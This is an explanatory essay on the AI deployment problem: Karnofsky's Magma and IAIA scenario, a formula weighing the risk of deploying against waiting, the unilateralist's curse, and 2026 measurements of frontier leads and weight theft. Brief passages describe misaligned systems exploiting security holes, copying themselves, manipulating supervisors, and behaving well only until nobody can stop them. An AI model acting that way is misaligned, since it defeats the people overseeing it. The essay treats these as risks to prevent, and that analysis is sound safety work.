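# The deployment problem for a cautious leading AI developer

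## The problem and where it comes from

The AI deployment problem is the question of when and how a developer should build and use a very powerful AI system while unsure how safe the system is and how close others are to having one. Suppose a company can build a system able to do most scientific research. It has tested the design as thoroughly as it knows how and thinks the system is roughly safe. It also knows that several competitors are perhaps a year behind and taking less care. The company may cause a global catastrophe if it goes ahead and has misjudged its system, but if it holds back, a competitor may cause the same catastrophe a year later.

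In this literature, "very powerful" AI means transformative AI, which is AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky defined the term this way in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker he co-founded. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later reported, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Karnofsky's usual example is a set of systems that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology. AI with many new commercial uses and a noticeable effect on the economy would not meet the definition.

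"Safe" is harder to define. A system is aligned when it does what its developers intend. Developers train a modern system by repeatedly rewarding behaviour they approve of, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and they hope it has learned what they meant. A system is roughly aligned when the evidence that it is aligned is good but incomplete, so some chance of catastrophic misbehaviour remains. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which make up nearly the whole system. Whoever copies the weights therefore has the model, and running a copy is cheap compared with producing the weights. A competitor who steals them eliminates the developer's lead, which is the time that competitor would otherwise need to reach the developer's present capability.

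In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) named the two dangers the company faces. Action risk is the chance that the developer's own system causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk is the chance that someone else's system causes one that the developer could have helped prevent. He thought inaction risk could well be larger, since anyone who deploys when a careful company has declined to is probably less careful. But he did not consider action risk remote, because just giving a misaligned system free access to the internet might be enough to cause a catastrophe if the system could exploit security holes, copy itself and manipulate people into helping it.

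### Racing through a minefield

In February 2022, Karnofsky wrote in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* that a shortage of good research was holding up work on the problems he cared about most. One question he wanted answered was how an AI company or government should act as it nears transformative AI, and what that implies for how it should act now. He and Muehlhauser had started calling this the AI deployment problem. Later that year he analyzed it at length for specialists, and in December he condensed the analysis for general readers in *Racing through a minefield*.

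The essay compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Each player wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger every player, so a careful player cannot make itself safe by dropping out. Karnofsky divides the players into cautious and incautious by how seriously they take the risk of misaligned AI. His basic hope is that the cautious players together can always contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying a misaligned system or by stopping that system from doing catastrophic harm. Containment probably requires powerful AI, and if every cautious player gave up AI development, the incautious ones would end up with the stronger systems.

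A cautious developer is one that accepts real commercial or strategic losses to reduce catastrophic risk. Defining the word by conduct is more useful because any company can easily call itself cautious, including one that worries in public but gives nothing up.

The argument rests on three premises. Transformative AI could arrive fairly soon. There is a substantial risk that such systems will develop dangerous aims of their own, and avoiding this may take a lot of extra work. It is also hard to tell whether a given system has such aims. Karnofsky illustrates the last point with King Lear, who learned how his daughters would treat him only once they had power over him. If developers penalise every bad act they catch, they may teach a system to behave well or only to behave well until nobody can stop it, and the two look the same during testing.

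I'd be wrong to weigh these equally.

The third premise matters most. If a test could settle whether a system was dangerous, a careful developer could run it and publish the result to show competitors the danger of what they were about to do. Without such a test, an optimistic competitor and a worried one can look at the same system and both sound reasonable. The problem would remain even if safety took little extra effort. Karnofsky considers a world in which a safe system takes only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, and still finds it nerve-wracking because so many players might not make that extra effort.

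### Magma and the agency

To get from the image to advice, Karnofsky used a method he calls nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He modelled the word on "nowcasting", as when a polling site estimates who would win an election held today. Many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another, so he assumed a particular setting in order to say something definite. He also saw most value in thinking ahead about worlds where transformative AI comes soon, because they leave the least time to think. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some ways later.

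The scenario centers on Magma, an imaginary AI company whose name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to believe that it can build transformative AI within a year, using the human-feedback training already described. It can see little of what goes on inside its models. For safety's sake, it can deploy a system six months to two years later than it otherwise would, without much chance that someone else deploys a comparable one first. Magma might have this extra time because it has better funding, algorithms or staff, or because its nearest competitors are about as cautious as it is.

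Karnofsky's scenario includes, alongside Magma, a hypothetical International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. As a nonprofit, it would need companies' permission to monitor them. Karnofsky mostly imagines its power as informal, coming from the excellent people it has attracted and from governments that usually follow its recommendations.

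He also assumes that Magma and IAIA both have good intentions and act well, and that each sees the other that way. He calls this setup rosy but defends it as a way to show the possible strategies. This is a large assumption, and without it Magma may have to limit itself to measures that do not need IAIA's help, while IAIA may have to treat Magma as another project to restrain.

The background assumptions are open to question too. If the world has changed little when transformative AI is a year away, the transition must be very abrupt, and Karnofsky himself expected a slower one. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes it as a bet to concentrate on worlds where AI changes little until extremely advanced agents arrive. The bet depends partly on progress being too fast for other transformative technologies to develop and spread first. Magma's comfortable lead is also questionable.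 *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an informal plan that borrows the company's name, puts its Magma within a few months of the frontier as of early 2025. That Magma reaches one of three outcomes: its AI systems take over the research from its staff, the leading developers agree on a long pause, or it slows down alone and the others overtake it.

### The three phases

Karnofsky divides the story into three phases and warns that the boundaries may be fuzzy. In phase 1, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma may be close to building one, or may have built one that it does not trust enough to use. Its main job is alignment, but it also needs security that stops outsiders from stealing the weights and stops a system that is not yet aligned from escaping. Magma also looks for deals with other companies, from sharing information to merging, to reduce competitive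 pressure. He expects these deals to become easier once Magma is visibly ahead, because companies currently disagree about which of them will matter.

Magma's remaining task in this phase is to produce what Karnofsky calls public goods, such as demonstrations that a model will exploit a security hole or manipulate its supervisor, and methods for preventing such behavior. IAIA spreads these and presses other projects to behave more like Magma. Both have to be selective about what they share. They can share safety methods with almost anyone and must keep the model's weights private, but much material falls in between, because evidence of how dangerous a system is also tends to show how capable it is. Karnofsky would sometimes share such material only with cautious developers, though he leaves open how Magma should decide which developers are cautious.

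Phase 2 begins when Magma can be confident that some of its systems are both very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Other developers are still dangerous, so Magma turns to defensive deployment, which means releasing a system judged safe to reduce the harm that other systems can do. Much of this is hardening, or making computers, infrastructure, public health and institutions harder for any AI system to attack, whoever built it. Magma's models find and patch software vulnerabilities before a misaligned system can exploit them, and alert people to signs of dangerous activity. By doing ordinary paid work across the economy, they also make it harder for a misaligned system to earn money or win allies.

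Magma also continues its alignment research with help from its own AI, and tries to make the methods practical enough for others to adopt. IAIA can turn the best methods into a standard, requiring each system to do at least as well in alignment tests as an equally capable system trained with those methods. Magma also keeps improving its systems' capabilities, because the defence works only while the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. Karnofsky imagines several rounds of this work, each allowing more time for the next.

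He lists ways it could go wrong. Alignment methods that worked on one generation of systems may fail on a stronger one. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones. The incautious developers may also spend more and pull ahead. For those cases he discusses drastic measures, with governments suppressing dangerous projects by force if necessary.

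In phase 3, the risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere, including among developers who were once careless. The main remaining danger is that some people may use obedient and very powerful systems to seize power and entrench themselves. Magma might then support a coalition that it expects to govern well. If the world still consists of many governments that mostly respect one another's borders, Magma might instead build technology that lets people in general do more. Karnofsky does not want Magma to redesign the world's governments along the way. His end goal is advanced technology that is safe and widely available.

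The phases could be described more briefly as before anyone solves alignment, after one developer solves it, and after it is no longer a problem for anyone. Karnofsky dislikes this version because he doubts that there is a single alignment problem that gets solved at one moment. On his view, each more capable system brings its own alignment problem, so in phase 2 Magma would face the problem again with every stronger model it trains.

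### Why ordinary incentives fall short

Very little of what Magma does would be profitable. A company that sells AI has a strong incentive to remove misbehaviour that customers can see, but Karnofsky worries that this produces systems that are safe enough to sell and still capable of causing a catastrophe. Checking for hidden aims takes different and less profitable work, such as examining a model's internal states or using some systems to monitor others. Commercial incentives also fall short on security, because a business needs reasonable protection against hackers but does not ordinarily need to withstand a determined foreign intelligence service.

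Markets do not reward companies for agreeing to slow down, and antitrust law may forbid some of these agreements. Shareholders could sue a standard corporation for withholding a profitable product, even one that posed a risk of global catastrophe. When one company puts all its resources into its next product, any competitor that diverts staff and computing power to safety falls further behind. A cautious company's disadvantage therefore grows as fewer of its competitors are cautious.

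In the 2022 essay, Karnofsky illustrated the race with two companies that would both love to move slowly but hurry because each fears the other. He has since come to think this picture explains very little. In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many players do not want to slow down at all, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies. By then he worked at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and his wife was a co-founder and its president, which gave him a large financial stake in the company. The argument suits his employer, and he based his estimate of the slowdown on judgement rather than measurement. The same reasoning has since entered company policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s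 RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic justified its revised safety policy of February 2026 partly by arguing that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone.

Whichever account of the race is right, a developer in Magma's position has a limited set of options. It can wait and use its lead to make the system safer. It can deploy the system for defence. It can give other developers and governments evidence of the risk and standards for managing it, or make agreements with competitors and find ways to check that everyone keeps them. It can hand the system over to a government or an international body. The most extreme option is to use the system to stop the other projects by force, which some writers call a pivotal act. The developer can pursue several of these at once, but they draw on the same staff, computing power and few months of lead.

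## Weighing the risk of deploying against the risk of waiting

All of these options take time, so the developer has to decide how long to hold a system back. In a footnote to *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky says that a developer should, in theory, deploy when not deploying is riskier. This rule compares action risk with inaction risk at a single moment. A developer that can wait also needs to consider how these risks change, because its own system should become safer as the work goes on, while the danger from competitors accumulates.

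### The rule as a formula

Suppose the developer deploys after T months, and let p(T) be the chance that the system then causes a catastrophe. Until that day, competitors are a danger too. Their hazard rate, h, is the chance per month that one of them causes a catastrophe, given that nobody has caused one yet. Finally, c is the chance that competitors cause a catastrophe after the developer has deployed. The world has to get through the wait, the deployment and the period afterwards, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

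exp(−hT) × (1 − p(T)) × (1 − c).

The first factor is the chance of getting through T months when the risk is the same each month. If that risk is 1%, a year of waiting carries a total risk of about 11%.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed today, and every six months of safety work divides that chance by about 2.7, so that p(T) = 0.20 × exp(−T/6). Suppose also that h is 1% a month and c is 5%. These numbers are illustrative.

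| Months of waiting | Risk from the developer's system | Risk from competitors during the wait | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 76% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 82% |
| 7.6 | 6% | 7% | 83% |
| 12 | 3% | 11% | 82% |
| 24 | 0.4% | 21% | 74% |

After 24 months the system is almost perfectly safe, but competitors have had so long to cause a catastrophe that the developer would have done slightly better to deploy on the first day. The best wait is about 7.6 months, though any wait between 4 and 12 months comes within about one percentage point of the best result.

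To find the best T in general, take the logarithm of the formula, which turns the product into a sum, and set its rate of change to zero. The result is

−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) = h,

where p′(T) is the rate at which p changes per month, a negative number while the system is getting safer. The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of a safe deployment from waiting a little longer. The right side is the proportional loss to competitors over the same time. The developer should wait while the gain is larger and deploy when the two are equal.

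In the example, p falls at a monthly rate of one sixth of its current value, and the condition becomes p = 6h / (1 + 6h). If h is 1% a month, the developer should deploy once the system's risk has dropped to 5.7%. If h is 4%, it should deploy when the risk reaches 19.4%, after about six days, and if h is above roughly 4.2%, it should deploy immediately. If h is 0.25%, it should wait until the risk falls to 1.5%, which takes about 16 months. The value of c doesn't affect the best date as long as c doesn't depend on when the developer deploys.

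The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, solved a close relative of this problem. His best launch time is

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ),

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the hazards before and after a successful launch. With m₁ at zero, m₀ at 1% a month and r at one sixth, this again gives 7.6 months. Bostrom also found that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, and the example behaves the same way. If the system's risk fell by a factor of 2.7 every month, the best wait would be three months, because the work would soon be done. If the same improvement took two years, the best wait would be under one month, because waiting would buy so little.

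His conclusions about actual dates don't carry over, though. His hazards are ordinary death rates, and he maximises the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes this is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so in a choice between launching now and never launching, he would accept any risk of universal death below about 97%. Anyone who also counts the loss of future generations should accept only a far lower risk. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but he set that topic aside, according to a note on the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

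### What the formula leaves out

Both p and h are guesses, and so is the speed at which p falls. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys. In his scenario, a regulator caps the hazard from a company's models at about 1% a month. Without protection, the strongest model at the end of the scenario would be 57 times as hazardous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17. Gan derived the 2.9 months from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the true figure could easily be twice as long. The job would then take 34 months, more than the 30 months that the scenario allows for all development.

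The smooth decline in p is also a simplification. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a powerful system first exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use its help. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown as the tractable problems run out. If he is right, the first months of waiting help more than the example suggests, and later months help less. By the same reasoning, pausing before the system exists is a poor substitute for pausing afterwards.

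Testing improves the developer's estimate of p but often leaves it imprecise. In one of Bostrom's models, the developer starts out not knowing whether its system's risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is very weak evidence. Starting from even odds, even ten independent passes would leave nearly one chance in four that the system was the riskier one. Under such uncertainty, Bostrom recommends deploying early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing, rather than setting a fixed date. This only helps if the people in charge are willing to change their plans after a bad result.

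Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to work on safety. If the developer in the example stopped its safety work and held the system back for 7.6 months, p would stay at 20% and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 76% to 70%. Models of the problem can make this easy to miss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states competing to build AI, assumes that they learn about safety while they wait. But a company under commercial pressure may put its best staff on the next product during the delay, in which case the assumption fails.

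The formula also assumes that deployment protects people from competitors, replacing a risk that grows every month with a single risk of 5%. Without that protection, competitors would add 1% a month whatever the developer did. Their contribution would be the same for every T, so the developer should wait for as long as its system kept getting safer. Deployment could even make competitors more dangerous by showing them what is possible or by frightening them into moving faster. If it raised c from 5% to 15%, the best achievable result in the example would fall from 83% to 74%. If c is lower for later deployments, perhaps because competitors have adopted better safety methods by then, the developer has a further reason to wait. The case for deploying early therefore depends on what the system will do for defence, and a developer that cannot say what that is has little basis for citing inaction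 risk.

### State risk and step risk

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer's own system is dangerous only at the moment of deployment. Gan divides the risk more finely, using a distinction he credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk is the danger of having a system of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the system exists. Step risk is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A developer that slows down therefore faces the same step risk but more state risk along the way. If it stops advancing altogether, it avoids step risk for the time being, but state risk continues to accumulate.

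Delay can still pay off because safety knowledge reduces both kinds of risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts this into one equation, in which the hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × exp(−S),

and S is the stock of safety knowledge built up so far.

Suppose that state hazard is 1% a month and that an advance to the next level of capability carries a total step hazard of 0.30. (Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − exp(−H).) If the developer learns nothing about safety on the way, slowing the advance from six months to twelve raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 34%. If safety research instead halves both hazards every six months, slowing down lowers the chance from 23% to 20%. This gain comes entirely from reaching the risky steps with more knowledge. If there were only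 state risk, slowing down would add danger however steadily the research went, because each extra month would add some exposure and there would be no steps to make safer. That last result relies on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses top human experts, for example because a system still under control can then help to align its successors.

State risk also shortens the wait in the earlier example. An undeployed system can escape, or a competitor can steal its weights. If these risks add another 1% a month, the hazard on the right side of the condition doubles and the best wait drops from 7.6 months to 3.7. Good security therefore lets the developer wait longer, as well as helping it keep its lead.

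The claim that step risk does not depend on speed is questionable. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. He thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world could not first adapt to weaker systems. If he is right, a pause could increase the step risk that follows, and a developer considering one would have to ask what else will advance before it resumes work.

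### Judging one's own system

Karnofsky warns in a footnote that a developer will easily persuade itself that its own systems are safer than other people's. If the true risk in the example is 20% but the developer believes it is 5%, it will deploy at once, because its estimate is below the formula's 5.7% threshold for deploying. It will expect a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the actual chance will be 76%, compared with 83% if it had waited.

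A developer that thinks too badly of its competitors makes the same mistake. If it puts h at 4% a month when the true figure is 1%, it will deploy within a week and again end up with about 76%. The opposite error does less harm here. A developer that puts h at 0.25% waits almost 16 months and ends up with 80%. A company that thinks highly of itself will tend to both underestimate p and overestimate h, and each error makes it more likely to deploy early.

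Developers do reason this way in public. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes three cases in which someone justified moving faster by claiming to be better at safety. In one, Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to the faults he saw in OpenAI and Google. The belief can be sincere, and one of the companies may even be right. But they cannot all be the safest, and each stands to gain money and prestige by concluding that it is.

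The physicist Joseph Rotblat's work on the atomic bomb is a precedent for overestimating a rival. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was reasoning under wartime pressure about a rival he could not observe. An AI company would be making the same kind of estimate, but with a commercial interest in the answer that Rotblat did not have.

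### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased developers can get into trouble if there are several of them. The unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues call it, arises when each member of a group can take some action that affects everyone and each relies on its own judgement. If the action is harmful, it takes only one person who overestimates its value for the harm to happen. When each of N people has a chance q of making that error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

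1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose that five developers each hold a dangerous system, and that each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one deploys. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or unusually optimistic, because the most favourable estimate determines whether a system is deployed, and the most favourable of five estimates is usually too high. The same effect raises h for each developer, since any of the other four might make the error. If they all respond by hurrying, they make each other's estimates worse. Models with several competing firms are meant to capture this feedback.

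Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The first is for developers to pool their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may not produce agreement, and in AI some of the evidence would be dangerous to share. The second is for a developer to correct its own estimate. It would imagine that every other developer had considered the same question and declined to deploy, then ask whether it still believed deployment was wise. In a simple statistical version of the problem, a lone decision-maker would act on any apparent benefit, but each member of a group of four should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the usual error. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, but the more developers there are who could deploy, the stronger the evidence each should require.

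The remaining way is for each developer to keep its own opinion but let the group decide. In the example, a majority vote would approve a dangerous system only if at least three of the five made the error, which has about a 6% chance of happening. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines. AI developers have much more money at stake than the microbiologists did, and a vote is of little use if the most eager participant intends to ignore the result. National law does not fully solve the problem, because it can leave the most permissive country to decide for everyone.

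The argument applies only partly here, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas AI developers have different systems and some may be safer. They also point out that if any one member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides and the group does too little, so the curse doesn't justify giving everyone a veto. Requiring all five developers to approve a defensive deployment could easily keep a safe and useful system off the market while a less careful competitor caught up.

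### What outside review can correct

An outside evaluator, with or without a written safety case, can help most with the developer's bias about its own system, because the evaluator's staff do not own shares in the company and did not spend years building the model. It can also catch mistakes peculiar to one team. Suppose that each of the five developers needs a reviewer's approval, and that the reviewer also has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system. The chance that both make the error is 4% for each developer, so the chance that at least one of the five deploys falls from 67% to 18%.

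Most of that improvement depends on the reviewer's errors being independent of the developer's. If the reviewer uses the developer's tests and shares its theory of how AI systems go wrong, it will tend to be fooled by the same systems. If it makes exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 67%. This is a serious limitation when nobody has a reliable test for hidden aims, because a reviewer can reject weak evidence but cannot supply the missing test. Reviewers also stop some safe systems, and if deploying those systems would have protected people from competitors, stopping them adds to inaction risk.

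Reviewing one company's system provides almost no information about h either. Someone would need to examine the competitors too. Without this, a developer's claim that a careless rival is about to deploy would go largely unchecked. Voluntary review also doesn't restrain companies that refuse it. If only three of the five developers in the example accept a reviewer, the chance that at least one dangerous system is deployed is still 43%.

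## How large a lead is and how it is lost

Waiting helps only while the developer's lead lasts. Karnofsky assumed that Magma could delay for six months to two years, and in the example above the best wait was 7.6 months. Most leads that analysts measured in 2026 were shorter, although no measurement captures everything Magma would need to know.

### Three ways to measure a lead

Analysts usually measure a lead by comparing test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. To measure how far behind a model is, an analyst counts the days from when a competitor first had an equal or better model until the lagging model's release.

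Estimates of a lead's size can be very uncertain. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 152.7, slightly below the 153.4 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached seven months earlier. But the confidence interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 159.7. Its lag would be about ten months at the bottom of that range and about two months at the top. These extremes probably overstate the uncertainty, since some errors would shift every model's score together.

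Score gaps are also hard to convert into time. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 8 points would equal almost seven months. Yet *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points but only four months. The two estimates can differ because the best score rises in jumps. A major release immediately widens the score gap, but it doesn't change the date when the best closed models passed the weaker model's score.

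A single index also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 points to 164, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A developer worried about hacking or automated AI research needs to know who leads in those fields.

Another method is to compare the release dates of similar products, such as each developer's first system that can find software vulnerabilities by itself. This requires no index, but someone has to judge which products are equivalent, and release dates partly reflect business decisions. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, so the choice of date changes the lag by 13 days. Developers of open-weight models now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing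 its weights, more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews, according to a study by the analyst firm RedMonk described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

Neither method covers what a company has built but not released. Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. To allow for this, the true lead is

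public lag + time the leader held its model before release − time the follower held its own.

If the public lag is 64 days, and the leader held its model for 120 days before release and the follower for 30, the true lead is 154 days. Outsiders rarely know either holding period, and each company knows only its own. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a game model in which a longer hidden period increases the temptation to break a shared policy of restraint.

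### Leads in 2026

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and July 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company's lead can last longer than these figures for individual models, because the company may replace its own top model with a better one.

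The leading models were still close together on the index in the autumn. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 in October, and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. At 14 points a year, the three-point gap is less than three months of progress. After OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, that model and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

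The lag of open-weight models matters for a different reason. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

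*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports Epoch's measurement of the same lag on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. For general capability, the latest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time.

| Comparison with the closed frontier | Date | Lag |
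|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, ECI (Edwards and Emberson) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network attack (AISI) | Mid-2026 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber version of the ECI (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
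| Amazon Ergo, best US open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch's higher October figure doesn't show that the gap widened again, because Epoch used different tests. AISI's network simulations suggest that open-weight models are further behind at sustained attacks than at separate skills, but AISI considers this the weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations.

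Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading Chinese model in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, so its lag roughly measures the distance between the two countries' best developers. That lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and had grown to 93 by 3 December only because no better Chinese model had appeared.

Other estimates of the US lead vary widely. In November, Tom's Hardware suggested that it could grow to nine months, citing tighter US chip controls and better defences against copying, but showed no calculation. A month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the best Chinese models only 3% behind, a record low (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). But that figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench, and such a gap can shrink simply because both models are nearing the maximum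 score. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks across several years because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The figures since September show no sign of that, but three months is too short to rule it out.

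By these public measures, a leading American developer is weeks to about three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and about three months ahead of the best Chinese one. The lag reaches the low end of Karnofsky's range only on some cyber tests. Unreleased models could make the true leads longer or shorter. More importantly, if the top three American companies would all hold back, the lead that matters would be their lead over the next developer. A company that cannot count on the others to hold back has only its own short lead over them.

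### How a lead is lost

Theft of the weights can end a lead in a day. In 2024 the research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five levels of protection by the attackers each should withstand:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
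- Level 5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND judged security level 5 out of reach at the time. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which places its goal near level 3. This gap is serious because a foreign state would have a strong reason to steal a transformative system.

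The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. Those of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying them would take 144 days, which would leave more time to detect the theft. The limit would not stop an employee who walks out with a disk or an attacker who can switch it off. A thief would also need hardware to run the model, and Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips. That hardware requirement would hold back a small criminal group but probably not a large competitor.

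Stolen weights don't include the methods for training the next model, so the developer can regain a lead if its own research continues. Leaked methods do more lasting damage, and they are harder to protect because the idea behind a training technique may take only a short conversation to explain. Employees also take these methods to new jobs, and California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements.

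Meta's recovery shows how quickly a well-funded company can catch up after hiring competitors' researchers. In mid-2025 it recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others for a new laboratory. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about that level four months earlier. Meta also had enormous computing power, so hiring explains only part of its recovery.

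A competitor can learn from a released model without breaking in or hiring anyone. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers are especially useful if they include the model's step-by-step reasoning. @IT reports that the White House stepped up its accusations of distillation against Chinese companies in July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

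Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributes. The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government test. That would make sense if distillation passes on the abilities users see most often better than the rarer skills needed for a difficult attack. Developers are responding by hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to separate the effect of these measures from the effect of the chip controls, which became stricter at about the same time.

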